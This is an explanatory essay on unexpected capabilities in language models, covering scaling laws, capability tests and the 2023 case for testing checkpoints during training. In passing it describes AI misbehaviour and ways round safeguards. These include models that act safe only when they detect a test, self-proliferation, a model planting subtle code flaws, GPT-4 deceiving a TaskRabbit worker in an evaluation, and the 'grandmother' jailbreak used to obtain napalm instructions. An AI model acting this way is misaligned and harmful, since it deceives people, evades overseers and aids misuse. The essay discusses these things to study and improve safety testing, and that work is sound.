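# Unexpected capabilities in AI models and the case for early-warning tests during training

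## How language models are trained, scaled and tested

An unexpected capability is something an AI model can do that its developers did not foresee, or did not notice once the model had it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), two widely cited papers, brought the subject into AI policy. Both papers propose that developers test for dangerous abilities while a model is still in training, and again before release. A test during training gives early warning if it reveals such an ability while the developer can still pause or change the run. Both papers deal mostly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

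### Pretraining, loss and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training begins with random parameters. The training program runs the network on text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Developers call this stage pretraining, and nobody programs in particular skills such as translation or arithmetic during it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes most other methods in modern AI as ways of harnessing what this simple process produces.

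Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of one tenth gives 2.30, and a probability of one gives zero. A model's loss is the average of these values over a large sample of text, preferably text the model was not trained on. Some authors instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

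Developers count training computation in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token: two for making a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four for calculating how to correct the parameters. Chinchilla, a 2022 model from the AI company DeepMind, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10²³ operations.

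A large training run can take months, and developers commonly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way to see how training is going. Each checkpoint is a working model, so a developer can test it like a finished one. But training programs usually make smaller and smaller corrections as a run nears its planned end, which lowers the loss. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, points out that a checkpoint from early in a long run therefore has a higher loss than a model whose full run, including this tapering, ended at the same number of tokens. This means that test results from a mid-run checkpoint slightly understate what that amount of training can achieve.

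### Post-training

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce more questions. Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' requests or solved problems in one field. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers, a person or program scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often score answers by checking the result or running the code.

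Post-training is no longer well described as a finishing step. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of ability began to improve faster in the months when developers started using more reinforcement learning, using more computation for each answer and training models to write out intermediate reasoning. Because these changes came at nearly the same time, it is hard to attribute the speed-up to any one of them.

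In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly measures what pretraining loss leaves out, using reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models whose base versions had equal loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, still rose over time about 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the figure carries over to the leading companies' closed models. If it does even approximately, a test on a base-model checkpoint can miss much of what the finished product will be able to do.

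### A scaling law for loss

Developers can usually afford to train a model of the largest size only once, so they want to know beforehand what they will get. The standard method is to train many small models, fit a formula to their losses and extend the formula upwards. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) established such formulas for language models. The version in most common use comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

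L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

- L is the predicted average loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens.
- e is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. (It is a fitted constant here, not the base of natural logarithms.)
- a/N^α is the extra loss from having a network of limited size.
- b/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.
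- a, b, α and β are positive constants. The exponents α and β set how quickly the extra loss shrinks as the model or the data grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues reported e = 1.69, a = 406.4, b = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These values were somewhat wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the same formula again. They got e = 1.82, a = 482, b = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which fit the recovered points much better. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added another error. The correction did not change the form of the law or its main practical lesson, that a developer with more computation should increase parameters and data in about equal proportion.

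With the corrected constants, the formula gives these values for Chinchilla and for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used about the same amount of computation:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size, a/N^α | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited data, b/D^β | 0.132 | 0.075 |
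| Predicted loss, including e | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss slightly, but its additional training data lowers it by more. The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the parameters removes about a fifth of the size term, and halving that term takes about seven times as many parameters.

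Extrapolations from this law may not be reliable. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) cites substantial evidence for the law's form, but also lists several rival formulas and notes that at very large scale the constant e is much larger than the other two terms. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the law to smaller runs, used it to predict larger ones, and found that the predictions got worse as the gap in computation between the two widened.

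The constants also belong to one recipe, meaning a particular network design, training method and kind of text. A better recipe changes them, and the formula doesn't account for new methods, so anyone using the law to forecast next year's loss has to guess next year's recipe as well as its scale. This matters when methods are changing quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined losses that OpenAI had published for 13 of its base models, all measured on the same held-out code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

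Even a perfect forecast of loss would not be enough to predict what a model can do. The predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by less than 0.03, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. The formula does not predict that gap. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has no bearing on any given skill. Two models could show the same fall in loss even if one had improved at predicting the wording of news stories and the other at predicting the digits in worked sums. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how average loss follows a smooth curve while scores on individual tasks can climb, level off or get worse. Abilities that are absent in small models and present in large ones are called emergent abilities. Researchers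 have tried to fit separate scaling laws to task scores.

### How a capability test works

Here, a capability is something a model can do when competently prompted and equipped, even if it doesn't do so by default. A capability test consists of a set of tasks and a scoring rule. The usual summary is the pass rate, the share of tasks the model passes.

Suppose a task is to multiply 17 by 24, which equals 408. An all-or-nothing rule such as exact match gives one point for "408" and zero for anything else. A graded rule might instead record the probability that the model assigns to "408". Suppose one model assigns 0.30 to 408 and 0.45 to the wrong answer 418, while a second model assigns only 0.001 to 408. If the tester takes each model's most probable answer, exact match gives both models zero, while the graded rule gives them 0.30 and 0.001.

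A graded score based on a model's probabilities requires access to those probabilities and a known right answer, but many important tasks have no single right answer. Testers can give partial credit instead, but they must then decide what counts as partly right. Anderljung and colleagues ask whether a mathematical answer is less wrong because it is numerically close or because only one operation was wrong. In the example above, 418 is close to the correct answer, 408, while 41 is far off but results from a single mistake, adding instead of multiplying. For a cyberattack on a practice network, a tester might give credit for each stage completed, but would have to judge which stages matter.

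Some tests need human participants. In 2023 Google DeepMind was developing a game called "Make-me-say", in which the model has to steer an unsuspecting human partner into saying a word chosen in advance. Such tests are slow and costly to run, but they are simple to score because the partner either says the word or doesn't.

Interpreting a pass rate requires knowing the score expected from guessing, the number of tasks and the number of attempts allowed. On a four-option multiple-choice exam, blind guessing earns about 25%. A score of zero on a small set of tasks is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, since a model that fails all 50 tasks in a set could still have a true pass rate of nearly 6%, by the usual 95% standard. A model with a 5% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in twenty independent tries about 64% of the time, and the 64% figure is more relevant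 if a misuser can try again.

### Elicitation, and why a score is a lower bound

The same model can score very differently depending on how the tester uses it. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. Testers do this mainly by writing better prompts, fine-tuning the model on similar tasks, and giving it tools such as a calculator, a search engine or a way to run code. Anderljung and colleagues compare a model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools available.

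Early users of GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, missed some of its abilities. Shevlane and colleagues note that the model had existed for many months before researchers showed that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to work through a problem step by step, could improve its performance considerably. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question is sometimes enough. The improvement needed no further training, so earlier tests without such prompts had underestimated the model's abilities.

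A test score is best read as a lower bound on ability. A pass shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may mean either that it cannot or that the tester chose a poor prompt or withheld a useful tool. A model that developers have fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests may also fail a weapons test despite having the knowledge. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing throughout development because tests at the end may reveal little about the base model.

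A test score is not always a lower bound on a model's ability, because lucky guesses and leaked answers can inflate it. If the test questions were in the training text, a model can pass by recall and still fail on a new problem of the same kind. Shevlane and colleagues suggest keeping some tests private for this reason.

### What counts as a dangerous capability

Anderljung and colleagues call a capability dangerous when it is sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, but they acknowledge that nobody has set an exact threshold. Shevlane and colleagues have in mind harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption of the social and political order. Both papers include help with weapons, such as enabling a non-expert to design and make a new biological or chemical agent. Both also include skilled cyberattack, which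 involves finding flaws in software, writing code to exploit them and avoiding detection once inside a network. Shevlane and colleagues add self-proliferation, in which a model breaks out of the system it runs on, earns money, rents computers and operates further AI systems on them.

The definition covers what a model could do. Shevlane and colleagues propose separate tests, which they call alignment evaluations, for whether the model tends to do it. They also propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that the model itself applies them harmfully.

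Anderljung and colleagues also compare the risk with what it would be without the model. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little danger, however well it scores on a test of that knowledge. A test of weapons knowledge therefore needs a baseline, such as what the model's user could do with a search engine and a library instead. Because the baseline and society's defences can both change, the same score can indicate different levels of risk at different times.

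## The 2023 argument, premise by premise

Between February 2022 and July 2023, researchers developed the case for testing models before they are finished. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) observed that developers could forecast a large model's loss but not its specific abilities. In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues used that observation as the basis for a testing proposal, which Shevlane (2023) summarised for a wider audience in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*. Two months later Anderljung and colleagues used the term "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" for the difficulty that dangerous capabilities can arise without anyone predicting or detecting them, both during development and after release.

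Neither of the 2023 papers numbers its premises, but the argument they share has five:

1. Some capabilities arise that a model's developers did not foresee or did not notice.
2. Dangerous capabilities can be among them.
3. Harm can come before a model's release, or be impossible to undo afterwards.
4. Tests can reveal a dangerous capability in time.
5. Developers will act on the results.

The conclusion is that a developer should test smaller models before a large training run, checkpoints at regular intervals during the run, and the finished model before release, and should keep testing the model after release.

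### Three meanings of "unexpected"

People call a capability unexpected for three different reasons, and often don't say which they have in mind.

- **Abrupt:** scores stay near the floor over a wide range of scales and then rise steeply.
- **Not forecast:** before training, nobody correctly predicted that the model would have the ability.
- **Unnoticed:** the model has the ability, but its developers don't know it.

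An ability can rise steeply without surprising anyone, and it can surprise people without rising steeply. It might improve steadily from one model to the next and still surprise a developer who never measured it. A steep rise might be expected if an earlier family of models had shown the same rise at the same scale.

Anderljung and colleagues give modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples of abilities that improved suddenly. The arithmetic example seems to come from a test called "modified arithmetic", made up of three-digit sums and two-digit multiplications. Ganguli and colleagues compare how well different sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 did ordinary three-digit addition. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

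The ability appeared abruptly in these scores, but the two largest models differ in size by a factor of 13, with no model in between, and a steady rise across that gap would have produced the same scores. The small models gave no basis for a forecast, because extending the scores of the smallest ones would have predicted a result near zero. But OpenAI's researchers did notice the ability, because they tested arithmetic and reported the scores in the paper that introduced GPT-3.

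Chain-of-thought prompting is a different case. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and found it poor at multiplication. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* traces the discovery of step-by-step prompting to July 2020, when early users, some of them playing the text adventure game AI Dungeon, found that GPT-3 could solve such problems if they set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the steps. Gwern also offers a simple explanation of why this helps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves a five-step problem about 59% of the time. If writing out the steps raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it solves the problem about 95% of the time.

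Academic researchers demonstrated the technique later than users did. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before each question and more than doubled the scores of the largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM on a set of math word problems. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and this one. In a January 2024 article for the website Lawfare, Anderljung and colleagues put the delay at nine months, counting from when GPT-3 became widely available to researchers. By Gwern's dates, users took only about two months.

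This previously unnoticed ability also appeared abruptly as models grew. Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helped only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they answered directly. A researcher who had tried the technique on a small model would have had good reason to drop it.

Larger models also do worse at first on some tasks, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes several such tasks, including hindsight neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was worth making from the odds alone, ignoring how it turned out. Accuracy fell as OpenAI's models grew, until GPT-4 got the questions right. Anderljung and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as evidence that further scaling can reverse a downward trend. A forecast based on the earlier models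 would have predicted a further decline. If the task had been a dangerous one, each new model would have looked safer than the last until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

| Example | Abrupt? | Not forecast? | Unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition in GPT-3 | Yes, as scored | Yes | No |
| Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3 | Yes, across model sizes | Yes | Yes, for months |
| Tasks on which larger models first did worse | Not necessarily | Yes, the trend pointed the wrong way | No |

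No one forecast any of the three examples, and that is enough for the first premise, whether or not the capabilities appeared abruptly. If a model's success rate at breaking into practice networks rises by five percentage points with every doubling of training computation, but no one has measured it, the developer will be just as unprepared as if the rate had jumped from zero. Anderljung and colleagues also cite milder examples, in which models improved on standard academic tests, including the MMLU exam, faster than forecasters had predicted.

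The first premise does not depend on the outcome of the dispute over "emergent abilities". Some researchers argue that sudden jumps are artifacts of all-or-nothing scoring. Anderljung and colleagues answer that all-or-nothing success is often what matters and that nobody knows beforehand which smoother score to track. Even if the critics are right, a smooth curve prevents surprise only if someone plots it before training and reads the right value from it.

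Models can also have abilities that nobody notices, because developers can't try every task. This supports the same premise independently, and better forecasting would not prevent it. Ganguli and colleagues stress that a language model accepts text on any subject, so whole areas of competence can stay hidden until somebody happens to ask about them. Anderljung and colleagues add that companies often let customers fine-tune a released model on their own data, which can create abilities that no test of the original model would have found.

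### Dangerous abilities among the unexpected ones

Ganguli and colleagues concede that their examples of abrupt improvement are "relatively anodyne", and they also tested an ability that many people would prefer language models not to have. They gave models of up to 52 billion parameters short descriptions of criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a scoring program designed to predict reoffending.

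The largest language model was also biased. When the description mentioned race, it wrongly labelled Black defendants as future offenders at 2.21 times the rate for white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Nobody had trained the language models to predict reoffending, but their accuracy rose with size, and the ability would have stayed unknown if nobody had tested for it.

The experiment only partly supports the second premise. It shows that pretraining can produce an objectionable ability as a by-product. But the predictions are wrong more than a third of the time, and the harm at issue, unfairness in the courts, falls far short of the mass harm that Shevlane and colleagues have in mind.

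The rest of the support comes from pretraining, which rewards better prediction of all kinds of text and doesn't separate harmless skills from harmful ones. Many dangerous skills are useful skills put to another purpose. A model that can find software flaws for programmers to repair has most of what an attacker needs. Shevlane and colleagues therefore think developers could unintentionally produce models skilled in deception, cyberattack or weapons design.

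Large-scale harm, however, is difficult to cause. Shevlane and colleagues note that even well-resourced terrorist groups set on causing it often fail. They expect the riskiest situations to involve several dangerous abilities in combination, some of which a user or hired workers could supply. One new ability will therefore often change little by itself, but it can also be the missing part, in which case a modest improvement has a large effect. A tester who checks each ability separately could miss that effect.

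In 2023 the second premise was still a forecast. In July of that year, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use did not appear to have capabilities dangerous enough to meet their definition. In a summary of the paper, they called the probability that the next generation would have them ambiguous, but high enough to justify acting. Acting under that uncertainty makes sense if proof would come only after the harm had occurred, which the third premise addresses.

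### Why a test at the end of training may come too late

A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but not one whose weights (the values of its parameters) are public. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Safeguards built into a model also offer little protection once its weights are public. The Lawfare article cites a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's openly released models for less than $200.

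This is a strong reason to test before release, but a single test of the finished model would be enough. The two papers also give reasons to start testing earlier.

One reason to test during training is the risk of theft. Training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running one cost vastly less, so a thief who copied the weights would get most of the value at a tiny fraction of the cost. Anderljung and colleagues point out that theft is possible before release, and they want tests partway through training so that a dangerous ability doesn't spread or grow stronger before anyone knows about it. Suppose a run lasts six months and such an ability appears in the third month. If the developer tests only at the end, it will spend three months guarding the weights as though they were harmless. If it tests earlier, it can tighten security while that still helps. The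 paper's evidence is indirect: it cites the history of computer crime, in which both states and lone criminals have taken comparably valuable files, but gives no case of anyone stealing a model in mid-training.

Companies also let their own staff and paid testers use models before release, and Anderljung and colleagues add that some models may never be meant for the public. Shevlane and colleagues single out coding assistants for AI researchers and engineers. A model able to insert subtle flaws into code could do harm inside the company that made it, possibly in the systems used to build later models. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest testing before internal use as well. A test at the end of training is early enough only if staff don't use checkpoints before then.

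Safety training is another reason to test before training ends, because a model that has learned to refuse can fail a test for an ability it has. Users may still get past the refusal. In April 2023, one user got ChatGPT to give instructions for making napalm by asking it to play the user's late grandmother telling a bedtime story. This reason supports a test between pretraining and safety training, but does not by itself justify tests halfway through pretraining.

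Finally, a developer can change course more easily early in training. Shevlane and colleagues list several responses to a worrying result: studying where the ability came from, changing the network's design, the data or the training tasks, and training a smaller or otherwise weaker model than planned. A developer that stops a third of the way through a run can use the remaining two thirds of the computation for a corrected run. One that finds the problem at the end has to pay for a second run or try to suppress an ability the model already has. The Lawfare article says developers "can't simply bolt on safety features after the fact" and may have to keep certain material out of the training data. According to the same article, companies will have strong incentives to release costly models widely, even without adequate safeguards, to recover what they spent.

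Testing a model partway through training is useful even if nobody will ever release that checkpoint. A model can cause harm before release if it is stolen or used internally. And if a half-trained model can already do something dangerous, the finished one very probably will be able to as well, and the developer learns this before spending most of the money. A clean result in week ten is only weak evidence about the finished model, so the developer must test again at the end.

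### Whether tests can reveal an ability in time

The fourth premise is that any standard for deciding whether an AI system is safe to release needs ways of finding out what the system can do. Shevlane made this point to a reporter in Fortune's *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023). The schedule in the two papers uses several sources of evidence because each can miss things.

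Before a training run, the developer examines its previous models and small experimental versions of the new one, and tries to forecast the new model's test results. Shevlane and colleagues want the developer to look for unwelcome trends too, including inverse scaling. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a worrying forecast should lead to more frequent tests during the run, or to safety and security conditions that the developer must meet before starting. During the run, the developer can measure the model directly by testing checkpoints. Tests of the finished model can also cover the effects of post-training and tools. After release, millions of users try things that no tester thought of, and Anderljung and colleagues propose repeating a lighter risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, to account for new prompting and fine-tuning methods.

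The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* disputes this premise most directly. A model's failure on a test hardly proves that it lacks the ability, and the think tank stresses how much any set of tests leaves out. A model that tells no lies in a hundred trials might still lie in a different situation. Testers also don't know how many abilities there are to find. The think tank concludes that safety rules based on testing for specific capabilities are not enough to protect society.

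Matuschak draws a similar lesson from chain-of-thought prompting. If the public had GPT-3 for well over a year before researchers recognised what it could do, reliable testing before release may be impossible.

Both criticisms are sound, but they refute a stronger claim than the argument needs. Shevlane and colleagues call testing necessary but not sufficient, and expect it to miss some risks. To justify the effort of the schedule, tests have to catch enough dangerous abilities early enough. A test that finds half of them is valuable if nobody treats a pass as proof of safety. GPT-3 also supports continued testing after release, since users found abilities then that OpenAI had missed. This is a weak reply for models with public weights, though, because after release the developer can no longer act on what it learns.

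Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Testers design tests for the threat models, or accounts of how harm might come about, that they can imagine, and a very capable model might cause disaster in a way they didn't imagine. Some risks also depend on facts outside the model. For example, it may later gain access to tools that don't exist yet, or society may prove more fragile than anyone thought. A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well just for the test. Finally, outside testing was barely developed in 2023.

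They also warn of overtrust, the danger that people put too much faith in good results and release a risky model. Unlike with the other limits, testing could increase the risk here, because a cautious company that would have held a model back for lack of evidence might release it after it passes a weak set of tests. The remedy is to report a pass together with how hard the testers tried and what they left out, though a busy executive may still read only the result.

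Testing can do direct damage as well. Other people can use a set of dangerous tasks as training material, and publishing that a model has a new offensive ability may encourage others to build one like it. In an evaluation of GPT-4, testers used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website. Testing can also have a slower effect, particularly when it happens during training. If developers keep changing or abandoning runs that fail, they select for training methods whose models pass. Shevlane and colleagues think this pressure is weaker than training on the tests directly, but fear that over many years it could favour models that only appear safe. More frequent tests give developers more chances to select in this way.

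### Abrupt abilities and warnings from weaker models

Each meaning of "unexpected" affects the first and fourth premises differently. Smooth growth that nobody forecast is the easiest to test for, because a developer who starts measuring will see scores rise from model to model and from checkpoint to checkpoint. An unnoticed ability is hard to catch, and testing more often doesn't help if every test uses the same poor prompts. Abrupt growth makes testing more necessary but also makes warnings less reliable.

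Ganguli and colleagues observe that many of the most surprising abilities appear only at large scale, which makes them harder to explore with smaller models. Shevlane and colleagues recommend studying smaller models before a large run, but they list emergence among the limits of their proposal, because an ability that appears only at greater scale makes that analysis "much harder". Anderljung and colleagues say that no rigorous method exists for determining in advance whether a planned model will have dangerous capabilities.

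The addition scores show how bad this could be. If three-digit addition were dangerous at 50% accuracy, tests on every model below 6 billion parameters would have shown no sign of danger. The 13-billion-parameter model's score of 8% would have been a faint warning, easy to dismiss as luck. The next model in the series scored far above 50%.

Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers avoid large jumps between one model and the next, for instance by limiting how much more computation a new model may use than the largest model known to be safe, with an allowance for better algorithms. In the addition example, a developer that at most doubled the parameters each time would have trained models with 26, 52 and 104 billion parameters on the way from 13 billion to 175 billion. If accuracy rose evenly with each doubling, these models would have scored about 27%, 46% and 66%, giving the developer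 a clear warning before crossing the line. But if the whole rise took place within a single doubling, the smaller steps would have given no warning. Smaller steps are also expensive, because each requires training another large model.

This makes checkpoint tests more important relative to tests on small models. A developer can test the model it is training as often as it likes, at intervals much shorter than the gaps between model sizes, and doesn't need a formula to extrapolate the results from one scale to another. If an ability appears abruptly across model sizes but develops over several weeks within a training run, checkpoint tests can catch it even if tests on small models missed it. If it also appears abruptly within the run, checkpoint tests won't give advance warning, but they will at least detect it soon afterward. This limits the time in which someone could steal the model or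 staff could use it without knowing about the ability. A developer that wants to stop before the model reaches the danger level would need a milder ability to appear first, with a safety margin between the two.

The argument is strongest when abilities are hard to forecast but grow gradually once they appear. Stressing sudden jumps makes the problem sound more urgent but weakens the case for early-warning tests.

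### Whether developers will act on the results

A warning is useful only if it changes what the developer does. Shevlane and colleagues say that a company should delay a planned training run, or pause one in progress, if the results are sufficiently concerning. They add that any change in training methods should address the cause of the problem, not merely improve the test score.

Delay is the most obvious practical objection. Testing a checkpoint need not stop the run, because the developer can test a copy on other machines while training continues. Delay comes when a result is alarming or when the developer waits for a slow test that involves human participants. Shevlane and colleagues answer that companies should treat interruptions as normal, have other useful work ready for the idle computers, and avoid firm promises to customers or investors about a model's release date. These steps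 would make a pause less disruptive, but a competitor could still keep training during it, which is probably what worries companies most.

Anderljung and colleagues concede that any burden on developers slows innovation. They believe, "tentatively" and on balance, that rules limited to a small set of the most advanced models would be worth it, since harm from untested models would also slow innovation by provoking a backlash. The Lawfare article adds that such models were likely to cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, so the expense would fall on a handful of rich companies, though it acknowledges that this could leave the market more concentrated. Neither paper estimates how much the tests would cost or how long the delays would be, so this part of the case rests on judgement.

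Anderljung and colleagues cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that the leading laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreement was about as high for assessing risks before training. However, it is easy to agree with a survey statement, and companies' conduct after warnings came in 2025 and 2026 is better evidence.

Ganguli and colleagues had already given reasons for doubt. Average performance improves predictably with scale, so investing in a larger model is less risky than most research, and companies also gain prestige and scientific opportunities from building one. Developers therefore have reasons to keep building larger models even though they can't easily know what they will be releasing. Anderljung and colleagues think companies are unlikely to provide enough protection if left to themselves. Some of these authors worked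 for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the group writes in the paper's summary that it is healthy to suspect bias for that reason.

Sharing test results could even make AI development less safe. Dangerous abilities tend to rise with general ability, so a company that shares its results also shows its rivals how good its next model is. Shevlane and colleagues worry that a rival that learns it has fallen behind will cut its safety work to catch up. They suggest that companies tell each other promptly about unexpected misbehaviour, but report dangerous capabilities only when a model passes a high threshold, and withhold the details until release.

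## Emergent abilities and the claim that they are artifacts of measurement

If dangerous abilities appear abruptly as models grow, tests on smaller models give little warning of them. In 2023 most of the evidence that abilities appear abruptly came from a survey, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). In their policy papers, Anderljung and colleagues reprint the survey's chart of sudden improvements, and Shevlane and colleagues cite work led by Wei when they write that developers often fail to foresee new capabilities. In April 2023, shortly before both papers appeared, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the models.

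### The 2022 survey

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They add that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted such an ability. On a chart of test scores against training computation, the scores stay near chance up to some scale and then rise well above chance.

The survey mostly gathers results that others had already published. Its main examples come from five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's PaLM and its dialogue model LaMDA. In most of the tests, the prompt contained a few worked examples and the model had not been trained on the task itself. The table below gives five of the curves. The last column is the increase in training computation between the last model that scored near chance and the first that scored clearly above it.

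| Task | Last model near chance | First model clearly above chance | Increase in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified arithmetic | GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | GPT-3, 13 billion | 1.9 times |
| Modified arithmetic | LaMDA, 29 billion | LaMDA, 69 billion | 5 times |
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM, 62 billion | PaLM, 540 billion | 9 times |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) | Gopher, 7.1 billion | Gopher, 280 billion | 43 times |
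| MMLU (academic and professional exam) | Chinchilla, 7.1 billion | Chinchilla, 70 billion | 66 times |

Some of these curves are better evidence of abruptness than others. The survey has no scores for Chinchilla models between the two in the last row, so a steady rise over that 66-fold increase in computation would look the same. The GPT-3 arithmetic result is more persuasive because the score rose from near zero within a single doubling, though the 13-billion-parameter model still got only 8% of three-digit additions right.

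The Word in Context benchmark shows how a flat curve can mislead experts. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it when given one worked example. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the cause might be the model's design, which reads text in only one direction, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both. PaLM later beat chance with the one-directional design, using about eight times as much computation as GPT-3.

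Wei and colleagues also looked at how common such curves are. Two of them sorted by hand the 210 tasks in BIG-bench, a collection of language-model tests contributed by many researchers. Scores rose smoothly with scale on 58 tasks. Another 67, about a third of the total, met the definition of emergence (25 with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and 42 more only with PaLM). On 45 tasks no model beat chance. The remaining 40 fitted none of these descriptions, mostly because models beat chance but did not improve consistently with scale. Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. Arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent tasks, which surprised them because some of the earliest examples had been arithmetic.

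Wei's longer list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, became the usual source for the number of known cases. According to The Decoder's *Hidden abilities of large language models*, 67 of the 137 came from BIG-bench and 51 from MMLU. The MMLU cases are individual exam subjects, so the list contains far fewer than 137 independent discoveries.

Abilities don't always appear at the same scale. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks on which the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models had not, although it had fewer parameters and used less computation. Wei and colleagues think better training data and design changes may explain this. Fine-tuning models to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters or more, but another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model. A developer therefore can't assume that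 an ability is out of reach just because earlier models of the same size lacked it.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Wei and colleagues had warned that exact match can hide small, steady improvements when the answer is long. Schaeffer and colleagues turned this warning into a mathematical model. They assume that the loss on each token of the correct answer falls smoothly as a model family grows:

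loss(N) = (c/N)^α

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

exact-match score ≈ p(N)^K

average number of wrong tokens ≈ K × (1 − p(N))

- N is the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants.
- p(N) is the probability that the model gets any one token right. The second line simply reverses the definition of loss as a negative logarithm.
- K is the number of tokens in the answer.

If a model gets each token right with probability p, its exact-match score is a power of p, because every token has to be right. Schaeffer and colleagues use the term token edit distance for the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. This is roughly the number of wrong tokens, which falls linearly as p rises, so it improves as gradually as p does.

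The table is for questions whose answers are ten tokens long. Its last column shows the probability that a test with 100 such questions records no successes.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right | Chance of no success in 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | about 90% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% | 6% |
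| 0.8 | 2 | 11% | almost zero |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% | almost zero |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% | almost zero |

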